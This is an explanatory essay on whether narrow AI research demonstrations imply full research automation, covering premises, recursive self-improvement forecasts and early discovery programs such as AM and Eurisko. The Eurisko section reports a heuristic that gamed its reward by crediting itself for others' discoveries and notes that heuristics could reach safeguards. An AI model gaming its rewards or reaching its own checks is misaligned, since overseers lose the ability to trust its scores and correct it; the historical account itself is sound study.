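# Extrapolating from narrow AI demonstrations to automation of scientific research

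## The argument from a demonstration to full automation

Research automation is the use of machines to do work that scientists, mathematicians and engineers otherwise do themselves, such as searching the literature, proposing hypotheses, running experiments, proving theorems and writing papers. Computer programs have done parts of this work since the 1950s. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text and able to write code and operate software, now do far more of it. When such a system succeeds at something that used to take an expert, people often reason as follows:

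> An AI system has done research task X. So AI systems will soon do research.

Task X might be proving a theorem, making a training program run faster, or writing a paper that passes peer review. A *narrow demonstration* shows that an AI system did one kind of research task well under stated conditions. The argument's conclusion is about *full research automation*, in which AI systems would carry out all the work of research, repeatedly and across problems, at least as well as human researchers and without needing them. Reaching that conclusion takes several further assumptions, which people seldom state. When these assumptions go unstated, some observers mistake a narrow success for the start of full automation, and others dismiss real progress because earlier hopes failed.

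### The research cycle and the systems that enter it

The *research cycle* consists of choosing a question, designing a study, building tools, running experiments, analysing results, reporting them, and deciding what to do next. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) maps it as ten stages, from literature discovery to curation after publication, with an arrow leading back to the beginning. The arrow matters because one study's findings change which question is worth asking next. A system might therefore manage every stage once, on a question someone gave it, and still be unable to sustain a line of research.

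The stages also involve different kinds of work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work at AI companies between two main jobs, research scientist and research engineer. Scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. Much of the scientists' work depends on *research judgment*, the ability to choose questions, tell which evidence would settle them, and recognise when an approach has failed. People in AI laboratories often call this "taste".

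Most of the systems in dispute are *agents*, AI models that work through many steps towards a goal using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An agent's *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. A demonstration always tests the model and scaffold together, and a weak scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous research agent as a system that executes at least one stage of research and selects its own next action within that stage. This definition includes both a program that only proposes ideas and one that goes from idea to manuscript, so readers can infer very little from the label "research agent" about how much of the research cycle a system covers.

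An *automatic verifier* is a program that scores a result without human judgment. For example, a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows by the rules of a formal language, and a timing test measures how long a training program takes to run. With a verifier, an agent can try thousands of variants and keep those that score better, without a person looking at the failures. Ding and colleagues find that the most easily audited successes of language-model systems come from this arrangement. In *open-ended research*, no score fixed in advance can establish whether the question has been answered. A team that wants to know why a model misleads its users, for example, has to work out during the research what would count as an answer.

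*AI R&D* is research and development that produces better AI systems. It differs from every other field because those systems can then take part in the next round of research. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. A research note from METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, collects several incompatible uses of the phrase. Some people apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, which has been happening for years. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster than exponential growth, and others for growth that needs no humans at all.

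*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through many agents, human staff, evaluation programs and data centres, not just one program rewriting its own code. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that each round of improvement feeds the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which industry already practises and which levels off after some gains, from open-ended self-improvement.

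### Four claims that share one word

"AI is automating research" can mean at least four things, and people often cite evidence for a modest claim to support an ambitious one.

| Claim | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists researchers | Search, draft, code or calculate on request | Make every decision about what to do next |
| AI completes bounded tasks | Finish a specified piece of work alone | Choose the task, define success, use the result |
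| AI runs whole projects | Go through the research cycle on a question, from design to report | Set the field, the budget and the limits |
| AI replaces the research workforce | Run the cycle again and again, and choose the problems | Nothing on which the research depends |

If an agent makes a training program faster, that supports the claim that it can do bounded tasks, and engineers' daily use of the agent is evidence that it can assist them. Neither fact shows that the agent could run a project.

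King (2026), who helped build some of the first laboratory robots to choose their own experiments, offers a finer scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. His six levels of autonomy start with an ordinary computational tool at level 0. A level 1 system does a single bounded task, and a level 2 system does several linked tasks with repeated human intervention. At level 3, the system selects and runs experiments within a question and a set of actions that people have fixed. At level 4, it runs a research programme within a broad field, and at level 5 it identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods. Running whole projects corresponds roughly to level 4, and replacing the workforce would take level 5.

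A high level of autonomy would not be enough to show full automation, because King separates autonomy from capability, generality, reliability and the importance of the findings. He notes that important discoveries can come from systems at level 3, and that a system at level 5 can still turn out work that is trivial or wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines R&D as automatable when AI can independently make technological improvements that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. Even then, firms might keep employing researchers because new technology spreads slowly or because regulation prevents their replacement.

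### The five premises

With its missing steps written in, the inference from task X to the automation of research has five premises.

1. *The result is what it appears to be.* A machine-written paper may rest on a weak comparison, an experiment nobody can repeat, an invented citation, or one lucky result out of many attempts, as Ding and colleagues warn. People may also have done more of the work than the announcement suggests. Checking this premise requires no view about the future.

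2. *The tasks stand for research as a whole.* AI systems may succeed first at the tasks that are easiest to describe and to score. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe held that the tasks now passing to machines differ systematically from the rest in just this respect. If they are right, fast progress on those tasks only brings the next obstacle closer.

3. *Improvement will continue until it covers what is still missing.* Hardly anyone thinks that present systems can do everything, so the argument leans on a trend. A common yardstick is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. The curve has to keep rising, and the abilities that systems lack have to be ones that rise with it. Models could handle ever longer programming tasks without acquiring much research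 judgment.

4. *Automating the tasks automates and speeds up the whole.* A *bottleneck* is a part of the research cycle that limits the speed of the whole however fast the other parts become. Suppose that coding and running experiments take up 80 per cent of a project's time and that AI cuts this to nothing. The remaining 20 per cent still takes as long as before, so the project runs five times faster and no more. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The quantity at stake is the *acceleration factor*, the present rate of research progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period.

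5. *What holds for AI research and mathematics holds for other sciences.* Mathematicians have proof checkers, and much AI research runs entirely on computers. In biology and medicine the decisive test usually lies outside the system, and it is slow and expensive. Beneventano and colleagues argue that the amount of autonomy a system can safely have depends on how strong, how costly and how quick its verifier is, which would make success in mathematics a poor guide to success in the clinic.

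Someone who doubts only premise 5 can still accept the argument for AI research, and that narrower conclusion would still be momentous. The argument for science in general requires all five premises. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance that all five hold at about 33 per cent. The probability of full research automation may be higher, because even if the argument fails, automation might arrive by a route that today's demonstrations do not suggest.

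### Why forecasts of explosive progress depend on it

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Present-day forecasters apply this argument to AI R&D. They predict that more capable AI will find better training methods, that these methods will yield more capable AI, and that progress will speed up with each round. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that such forecasts "hinge on AI agents automating AI research". Many forecasters therefore see a narrow demonstration in AI R&D as an early sign that technology as a whole will advance faster.

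Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as a condition in which AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. Full automation of AI R&D does not guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than machines become better at finding them, or some input may run short. Partly automated research could also meet the definition if the feedback were strong enough. Whether machines can do all of AI research is therefore a separate question from whether progress will explode, although writers often treat them as one.

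People argue over the evidence so closely because the practical stakes are high. Toner and colleagues warn that if AI R&D were highly automated, people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to respond to its results. Participants in the workshop differed widely on how likely an explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and called for preparation now. The note for METR likewise found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks it considered, and so could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

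### Who draws the inference and who resists it

The leading AI companies predict that AI research will be fully automated, and they are also trying to automate it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) collects statements from the companies' chief executives, who expect an automated AI researcher within a few years. OpenAI has set dates for the goal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states the inference most candidly. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he assembles a "mosaic" of benchmark results and puts the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He grants that every benchmark has flaws and bases his case on the combined trend. But combining flawed measures reduces their errors only if their flaws differ, and most of the benchmarks in the mosaic are alike in having a fixed score. Clark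 himself raises this point about one item, writing fast low-level code for AI chips, where success is unusually easy to check.

A month later, Clark and Marina Favaro expanded the argument in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), adding internal company data to the public benchmarks. They use "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They write that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that Anthropic is delegating a growing share of AI development to Claude, and that this trend will lead to recursive self-improvement if it goes far enough and there is enough computing power. Like the Georgetown workshop, they distinguish engineering from research, and they concede that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

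Under the heading "What if we're wrong?" the two authors consider the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research. They reply that AI seldom advances through sudden insight, and that researchers mostly enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. They argue that even if Claude never acquires taste in choosing problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before, and progress would speed up. More boldly, they suggest that taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later gain, as happened with explaining jokes.

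The modest reply is easier to defend, but it supports only acceleration, not full automation. The bolder reply supports full automation but depends on comparing research taste to skills that are much easier to test. Anthropic describes three possible futures, which are a stall, compounding gains with people still setting directions, and full recursive self-improvement. It considers the second most likely on present evidence. It also expects a system capable of automated AI R&D to have skills that transfer to the rest of science, which is premise 5, but offers little argument for this.

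Kirgis and colleagues object mainly to premises 1 and 2. They observe that most demonstrations in AI R&D have an agent improve a fixed, narrow metric. An agent cannot find a good set of hypotheses, learn which evidence would settle a question, or learn when to abandon an approach and start again just by gradually raising a score. Papers that pass blind peer review do test open-ended work, but reviewers' decisions are inconsistent, and an acceptance does not show how many other machine-written papers failed. They therefore designed a test in which researchers grade an agent's attempt at a question the researchers have just answered themselves. The group's leading members disclose that they already thought runaway self-improvement was unlikely to happen soon. They also acknowledge that faster AI progress may not require the kind of open-ended research they study.

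More data may not settle the disagreement between the two camps soon. Toner and colleagues found that each camp held assumptions that let it reconcile unwelcome evidence with its view. Those who expect rapid progress can blame an AI system's failure at something simple, such as operating a mouse and keyboard, on poor software tools that someone will soon improve. If AI systems take over another set of tasks, those who expect a plateau can reply that these were the easy ones.

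## Discovery programs from 1956 to the 1980s and the predictions made from them

People began to predict that research would be automated almost as soon as programs could do any part of it. The early forecasts are useful to study because their deadlines have passed and because some of the people who built the programs wrote frankly about why progress stopped.

### The Logic Theorist and the forecasts of 1958 and 1965

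Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems belonged to propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The program worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, the target. It first searched its list of axioms and proven theorems for one it could turn into the target by substituting other expressions for the variables. If it found none, it searched for a known statement of the form "A implies the target" and then tried to prove A. For a target of the form "A implies C", it could also take a known theorem "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C". Each new goal could lead to several more, so the number of paths grew exponentially. The designers therefore added rules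 of thumb, which they called *heuristics*, for dropping unpromising paths.

The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the one in the book, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper about the proof on the grounds that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not notable. The result was mathematically minor, but it was a remarkable sign of what machines could do, and it emboldened the program's inventors.

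In "Heuristic Problem Solving" (1958), Simon and Newell wrote that machines which think, learn and create already existed. They expected these abilities to grow rapidly until, in the visible future, machines could handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. They also made four predictions for the next ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
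- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

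None of these predictions came true on time. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, and in 2026 AI systems proved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The forecasts about single tasks were decades early, but machines did eventually perform those tasks, so the missed deadline of 1968 did not mean that machines would never play championship chess. The 1965 forecast was a much larger claim because it covered all human work, and it was nowhere near true in 1985.

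The Logic Theorist gave that larger claim little support, because its task did not require general ability. Propositional logic is decidable, so a mechanical procedure can determine whether any of its statements is a theorem. In 1960 the logician Hao Wang reported a program that used such a procedure, with nothing resembling a mathematician's rules of thumb, and proved all of the more than 200 propositional theorems in *Principia* in a few minutes of computing time. Because the theorems were hard for people, observers took the Logic Theorist's proofs as evidence that it had some of the abilities people use to prove them. Critics later gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the assumption that an early success of this kind lies on a continuous path to general intelligence.

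### DENDRAL and BACON

Two later programs worked on the empirical sciences. The DENDRAL project began at Stanford in 1965 under the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Its task was to work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. The program generated the structures that a chemical formula allowed, used chemists' rules to exclude most of them, predicted a spectrum for each of the rest, and compared the predictions with the measurement. Chemists had published lists of what they believed were all the possible structures for certain formulas. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports that DENDRAL often found structures missing from those lists.

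DENDRAL did useful scientific work, but its builders had chosen the question, the possible answers and the test for judging them. Feigenbaum and others concluded from DENDRAL that expert performance depends more on specific knowledge than on general methods of reasoning. Companies acted on this conclusion in the 1980s by building "expert systems" for many trades. These systems were often impressive in their specialities, but they failed on cases slightly outside them, usually without any sign that the case was beyond what they could handle.

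Pat Langley developed BACON from the late 1970s, with Simon and others. The program used a few rules to look for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported a law. The figures below show how these rules lead to Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Distances from the Sun are in units of the Earth's distance, and periods are in years.

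| Planet | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. This product rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies the two and gets D³/P², which is constant.

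Langley, Simon and their colleagues argued that scientific discovery needs no special faculty, only ordinary problem solving guided by heuristics. Their program BACON supports this for the step it performed, which was finding Kepler's third law in a table of planetary distances and periods. Kepler had to work out the orbits from Tycho Brahe's observations, and he spent years on relationships that came to nothing. BACON's users had already done much of that work when they chose the two variables and supplied clean data, which made the law easy to find.

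### How AM got from sets to prime numbers

*AM*, Douglas Lenat's doctoral thesis at Stanford (Lenat, 1976), described a program of the same name that was unusual in having no problem to solve. The program chose mathematical concepts to study and proposed conjectures about them, so it attempted a part of the research cycle that the Logic Theorist, DENDRAL and BACON left to people. It wrote definitions, tried them on examples and searched for regularities, but it could not prove anything.

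AM started with about 250 heuristics and 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, deletion and equality. Number was not among the concepts. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them blank at the start. One slot held the concept's "worth", a number between 0 and 1,000. The definition was a short program that tested whether an object fell under the concept, written in Lisp, the language most AI researchers then used.

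The program ran a simple loop:

1. Take the task with the highest priority from a list called the agenda. A typical task is "fill in examples of primes".
2. Collect the heuristics attached to that concept and to the more general concepts above it.
3. Run them until the time and memory allotted to the task are gone. They may fill the slot, create a new concept, or propose new tasks with reasons for each.
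4. Put the new tasks on the agenda and begin again.

Every reason for a task carried a rating, R. Apart from scaling, AM computed the priority as

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2 A + 0.3 F + 0.5 C)

where A, F and C are the worth of the action, the slot and the concept. The worth of the concept counts most. Extra reasons help, but less than in proportion, since two reasons rated 100 combine to 141 and not to 200. The priority also determined how much time and memory the task received.

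AM's heuristics determined what it treated as interesting. One was to generalise a concept that has very few examples. Another was to study the inverse of an interesting operation. A third was to look at extreme cases: if an operation maps one set to an ordered set, examine the members that it maps to the extremes. Other heuristics raised the worth of concepts when an unexpected connection appeared between them.

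These rules led AM from sets to numbers. It looked for pairs of structures that were exactly equal and found hardly any, so it generated weaker versions of the equality test, one of which checked only whether two structures had the same length. One of AM's starting concepts was Canonize, an operation that turns objects into standard forms. For the same-length test, the standard form was a collection of identical tokens, one for each element, which amounts to writing three as three tally marks. In the run that Lenat presents, AM defined the natural numbers this way at task 44 and multiplication at task 57. It reached multiplication in four ways, including repeated addition and pairing every member of one set with every member of another. When the results agreed, AM's rules gave multiplication a high worth.

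By inverting multiplication, AM arrived at factors and at an operation that lists the divisors of a number. At task 66 it applied the rule about extremes to this operation. It found no number with zero divisors, and only the number 1 with one divisor. It found 24 examples with two divisors and 11 with three, and all 11 were perfect squares. At task 67 it took their square roots, and every root had exactly two divisors. AM computed the chance of a coincidence as below one in a thousand and raised the interest rating of "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600. The human user then renamed them "Primes".

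AM then examined the ways of writing a number as a product. In each of its examples, exactly one of these ways used only primes, and it conjectured that this holds for every number above 1, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It applied the same procedure to sums and reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but printed a warning that the conjecture would be "cute but useless". This apparent mathematical taste came from a note that a rule had attached to the concept of primes when AM created it from divisors. The note favoured conjectures about multiplication and division, whereas Goldbach's conjecture concerns addition.

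### What AM achieved and what people expected from it

In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), Lenat wrote that his program AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour. In the evaluation chapter of his thesis, however, he judged some 130 of about 200 new concepts to be reasonable things for a mathematician to look at, and about two dozen to be significant. The remaining 60 or 70 were "real losers". AM spent time on the set of even primes, which has one member, and repeatedly combined the operation "compose" with itself. Lenat counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of stupid misdirection.

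One of the insights concerned numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat had thought the subject dull, but AM's heuristics kept it on the agenda, and he then developed a small theory of these numbers by hand. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined such numbers in 1915. AM never developed the concepts of fractions, remainders or "greater than", and this stopped its progress in number theory.

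Lenat also experimented on AM to find out where its performance came from, which few builders of such programs did. When he set the worth of all starting concepts to 200, AM made much the same discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks also slowed it by a factor of about three. When he let it choose at random from the entire agenda and never discard a task, it slowed by a factor of at least a hundred. When he removed the concept of equality, AM never arrived at numbers. When he added basic concepts from plane geometry, without any new heuristics, it defined congruent and similar triangles. The exact settings therefore mattered little and the rules had some generality, but the main result depended on starting with the concept of equality.

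In his thesis, Lenat wrote that AM's performance declined as it moved away from its initial concepts, and that it could not progress indefinitely on its own. He also imagined the great mathematicians of each generation adding their heuristics to a system like AM, until it had more of them than any one person. Some readers expected even more. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM's performance, achieved by simple methods, "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". He added that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

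### Eurisko and the attempt to discover heuristics

Lenat first blamed AM's decline on its fixed heuristics. AM had acquired new concepts, such as primes, but no new heuristics suited to them. In 1976 he therefore began to plan Eurisko, a program that would explore heuristics as well as other subjects. Any better heuristics it found might then help it find still better ones, which made Eurisko an early attempt at recursive self-improvement on a very small scale.

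Eurisko stored heuristics in the same kind of record as mathematical concepts, with slots for their conditions, actions and past performance, so one heuristic could operate on another. In an example Lenat gives, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so Eurisko used another rule to generalise it, replacing "and" with "or" in the test for whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the change, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a condition. It tried these rules out with some probability, recorded how they performed, and kept two.

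At first this approach failed almost completely. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, an "if" part and a "then" part, and some were more than a page long. Changes to these blocks nearly always produced useless rules. The program improved only after Lenat divided them into dozens of slots, each for one type of condition or action, which shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Eurisko later proposed some new kinds of slot itself. Lenat had also written the control loop so that Eurisko could modify it, but modifying it always caused bugs.

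Eurisko became famous for its play in the *Traveller* Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. The battles required little tactical skill, so the better design usually won. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles against earlier versions, and compared winners with losers to extract design rules, such as "more armour is better". The most general rule was to choose solutions that are nearly but not quite extreme.

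Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. Its fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most of its opponents had about twenty large ships. In a typical first exchange of fire, the enemy sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost 5 of its own, which left 81 ships against 15. A few exchanges later, no enemy ships remained. After a lifeboat kept surviving in the simulations, Eurisko had also included a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. The organisers changed the rules to prevent such designs, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different one.

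Eurisko's victories are limited as evidence because Lenat guided the program and because it found loopholes in the game's rules, not principles of naval design. Lenat looked through the results roughly every twelve hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone. Under the game's rules, for instance, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, so the first such hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat admitted that such findings had little application outside the game. His aim had been to win it, and he thought the program's lack of common sense had helped. A similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so at least one human player had found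 some of the same loopholes.

Eurisko also found loopholes in its own reward system. One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what it was contributing, until they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture. Another heuristic recommended deleting all machine-written heuristics and was itself among the first deleted. Because heuristics had access to the entire program, they could also reach any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually put part of the code beyond their reach, as builders of self-modifying agents still have to do.

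Outside the game, Eurisko had mixed results. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand concepts and found 200 interesting ones. It found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, although the project's purpose was to find such rules. It did better at designing three-dimensional microchip components. After a Stanford electronics professor advised Lenat to describe the components at a higher level, Eurisko produced a compact device that performed two logical operations at once.

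Lenat concluded from these results that automated discovery works best in little-explored fields that a computer can simulate. He pointed out, however, that a program experimenting in a simulator built on Newton's physics might find Newton's laws, or an equivalent form of them, but could not find Einstein's.

### The dispute over why the programs had worked

In 1984 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, a critique by Ritchie and Hanna, together with a reply. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that researchers were building large, impressive programs without making their theoretical content clear, and that nobody could build further research on such work. They found that the published account of AM did not support Lenat's claim that its control structure simply chose the top task and carried it out. Some rules were entangled with other code or depended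 on what the program had done earlier. Some used undefined terms, such as "structurally similar", and another gave priority to anything the user had recently mentioned. A reader could not tell whether the discoveries came from the general heuristics in the thesis or from details that it left out.

Lenat accepted many of the specific criticisms. He had sometimes coded several of the published rules as one large block, so AM contained about 150 rules rather than 243. He maintained that the control loop was as simple as he had said and that the complications were inside the rules. The thesis offers some defence against the claim that the user steered AM, since it states that the discoveries it lists came from unguided runs. The user's name for "numbers with 2 divisors" helped readers see the output as number theory, but it did not help AM find those numbers.

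The more important part of the answer was a new explanation of AM's success, given in Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) and earlier in Lenat's paper on Eurisko. AM had really been searching among short Lisp programs rather than mathematical concepts, and a small change to a short Lisp program often yields another meaningful piece of mathematics. The definition of a "set of sets", for example, tests whether an object is a set and whether each of its elements is a set. If AM replaces "set" with "list" throughout, it gets a definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp descends from work on the foundations of mathematics, so it can express elementary mathematical ideas very briefly. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

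The same explanation accounts for AM's decline. AM built new definitions out of old ones, and they grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The number of possible programs rises exponentially with their length. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 300 million strings of five symbols, but almost 100 quadrillion strings of ten. Unless the number of useful programs rises as fast, a blind change to a long definition is much less likely to be useful. Heuristics had been long from the start, which explains why Eurisko failed with them until Lenat divided them into small pieces. Lenat and Brown conceded that any program producing enough short pieces of Lisp would produce some that an observer could read as mathematics. They considered this a discovery, and proposed looking for languages for other fields in which short expressions are useful as often.

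The explanation is plausible, but neither man had tested it properly. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an electronic newsletter for AI researchers, Dietterich (1987) observed that Lenat had blamed AM's limits first on the lack of new heuristics, then on the representation of concepts, and most recently on a lack of general knowledge about the world. Dietterich wrote that more than ten years after AM, nobody knew why it had worked. He suspected that its operations for creating concepts happened to generate many interesting ones, so that neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. As evidence he cited a program by Wei-Min Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, that tried out a set of such operations by brute force and found addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms.

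When Lenat had AM choose tasks at random instead of in its usual order, it slowed by a factor of at least a hundred. On a shared computer in 1976, that was the difference between an afternoon and several weeks, so the heuristics were necessary in practice. But faster machines can make up for a hundredfold slowdown, so Dietterich could still be right that AM's discoveries depended mainly on its starting operations. If so, Lenat made many of the discoveries likely when he chose those operations.

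### Why Lenat turned to Cyc

By 1984 Lenat had moved on to a different project. He no longer thought that better heuristics or representations alone would keep a discovery program going. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), which he wrote with Feigenbaum, argues that a program must know a great deal about the world it operates in, because in an unexpected situation it has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with something remote. AM and Eurisko could do neither. When their heuristics stopped working, they had no other experience to draw new ones from. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the limitation "surprising and daunting", because a machine would need most of what people take for granted before it could learn much by itself.

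Cyc was Lenat's attempt to supply this knowledge by having staff write down everyday facts in a formal language. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that they had put in a person-century of work since 1984 and had entered about a million axioms, covering about 100,000 general concepts. In *When Will Machines Learn?* he called the lack of such a knowledge base the major bottleneck to automatic knowledge acquisition by machines, and expected Cyc to lead to new progress in machine learning.

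Machine learning advanced by another route, and today's language models acquire broad knowledge in training rather than from hand-written axioms. Lenat worked on Cyc until his death in 2023, and it found some commercial uses, but it never became the independent learner he had hoped for. His diagnosis that his earlier programs lacked broad knowledge of the world has held up better than his remedy, since programs did become far more flexible once they had such knowledge. But he based the diagnosis on only two programs and never tested it by giving either of them that knowledge.

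### Which causes of failure could recur

Some of the obstacles that stopped these programs were specific to them. Lenat had to design the original slots and type in the starting concepts by hand, including 146 for a single game, and Eurisko added only some further kinds of slot. Present systems learn their representations from data. Lenat's computers were also far less powerful than modern ones. AM's runs ended after a couple of hours of processor time, when it ran out of memory at about 100,000 list cells, the small units in which Lisp stores data. Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours on the fleet game on a personal workstation of the early 1980s. In chip design, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and Lenat remarked that a rate of one in a billion would have put the task out of reach in that decade. Modern computers can search at much lower success rates. AM's decline is therefore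 weak evidence that a present-day system will decline at the same point.

The human contribution is harder to dismiss as outdated. In the fleet game, a person selected among the program's results each morning. With AM, the person did less during the run and more before and after it, choosing the starting concepts, recognising primes in the output, and developing the theory of numbers with many divisors. A reader who sees only the successes will credit the program with all of this work. Faster hardware does not remove the problem and may make it worse, because a program that generates more candidates gives people more to choose from.

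Gains can also run out when a system depends on a stock of ideas it cannot renew. AM did its best work close to the concepts Lenat had supplied, and its success rate fell as it relied more on concepts it had created. Eurisko was meant to find new rules, but it found no powerful ones in mathematics. Researchers still treat part of this problem as open. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes FERMAT, an environment in which a program can create concepts and propose or prove conjectures. FERMAT generalises HR, an earlier discovery program in the line of AM. One of its purposes is to let a system learn which concepts are worth developing, whereas Lenat wrote the rules for judging this by hand.

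A short demonstration will not show whether a system's gains are diminishing, because a system performs best while it is still close to what its builders gave it. If AM had stopped after its first hour, it would have progressed rapidly from sets to the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, and an observer extrapolating from that progress would have expected new mathematics within days.

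## The first-step fallacy and the replies to it

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the name "fallacy of the first step" to the kind of extrapolation one might make from AM's first hour. His objection applies to two premises of the argument for full research automation: that the tasks machines have done are representative of research as a whole, and that machines will keep improving until they can do the rest.

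### From doing something badly to doing it well

Bar-Hillel came to the objection through machine translation, a field whose first international conference he organised in 1952. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he described how the work had stalled. In 1952 researchers had worked through some translation programs by hand. The programs did little more than replace each Russian word with one or more English ones, yet an expert reader could usually make sense of the output with some effort. Researchers then learned to handle idioms and made progress with syntax, but the output still fell well short of a good human translation. Human translators use their knowledge of the subject to resolve ambiguities that grammar leaves open. For example, a physicist can usually tell whether the protons in "slow neutrons and protons" are slow too.

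He also calculated how much reading time the shortfall would waste. A translator took up to two hours to translate a page of a scientific article, and a machine took about a minute, for much the same fee. If a hundred scientists read the page, and the machine's version takes each of them twelve minutes instead of six, the machine saves up to two hours of translating but adds ten hours of reading. A faster machine would barely change this result unless its output also improved.

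*What Computers Can't Do* (1972), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, quotes Bar-Hillel telling AI researchers that the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the step from there to doing it well. As an example, Bar-Hillel said that a chess program's playing the first six or seven moves well does not show that it can play the rest of the game. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts how Bar-Hillel later tried this on a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The program made each of its standard opening moves within a second. At the tenth move Bar-Hillel deliberately played a move no expert would recommend, and the program computed for a minute and a half and then blundered.

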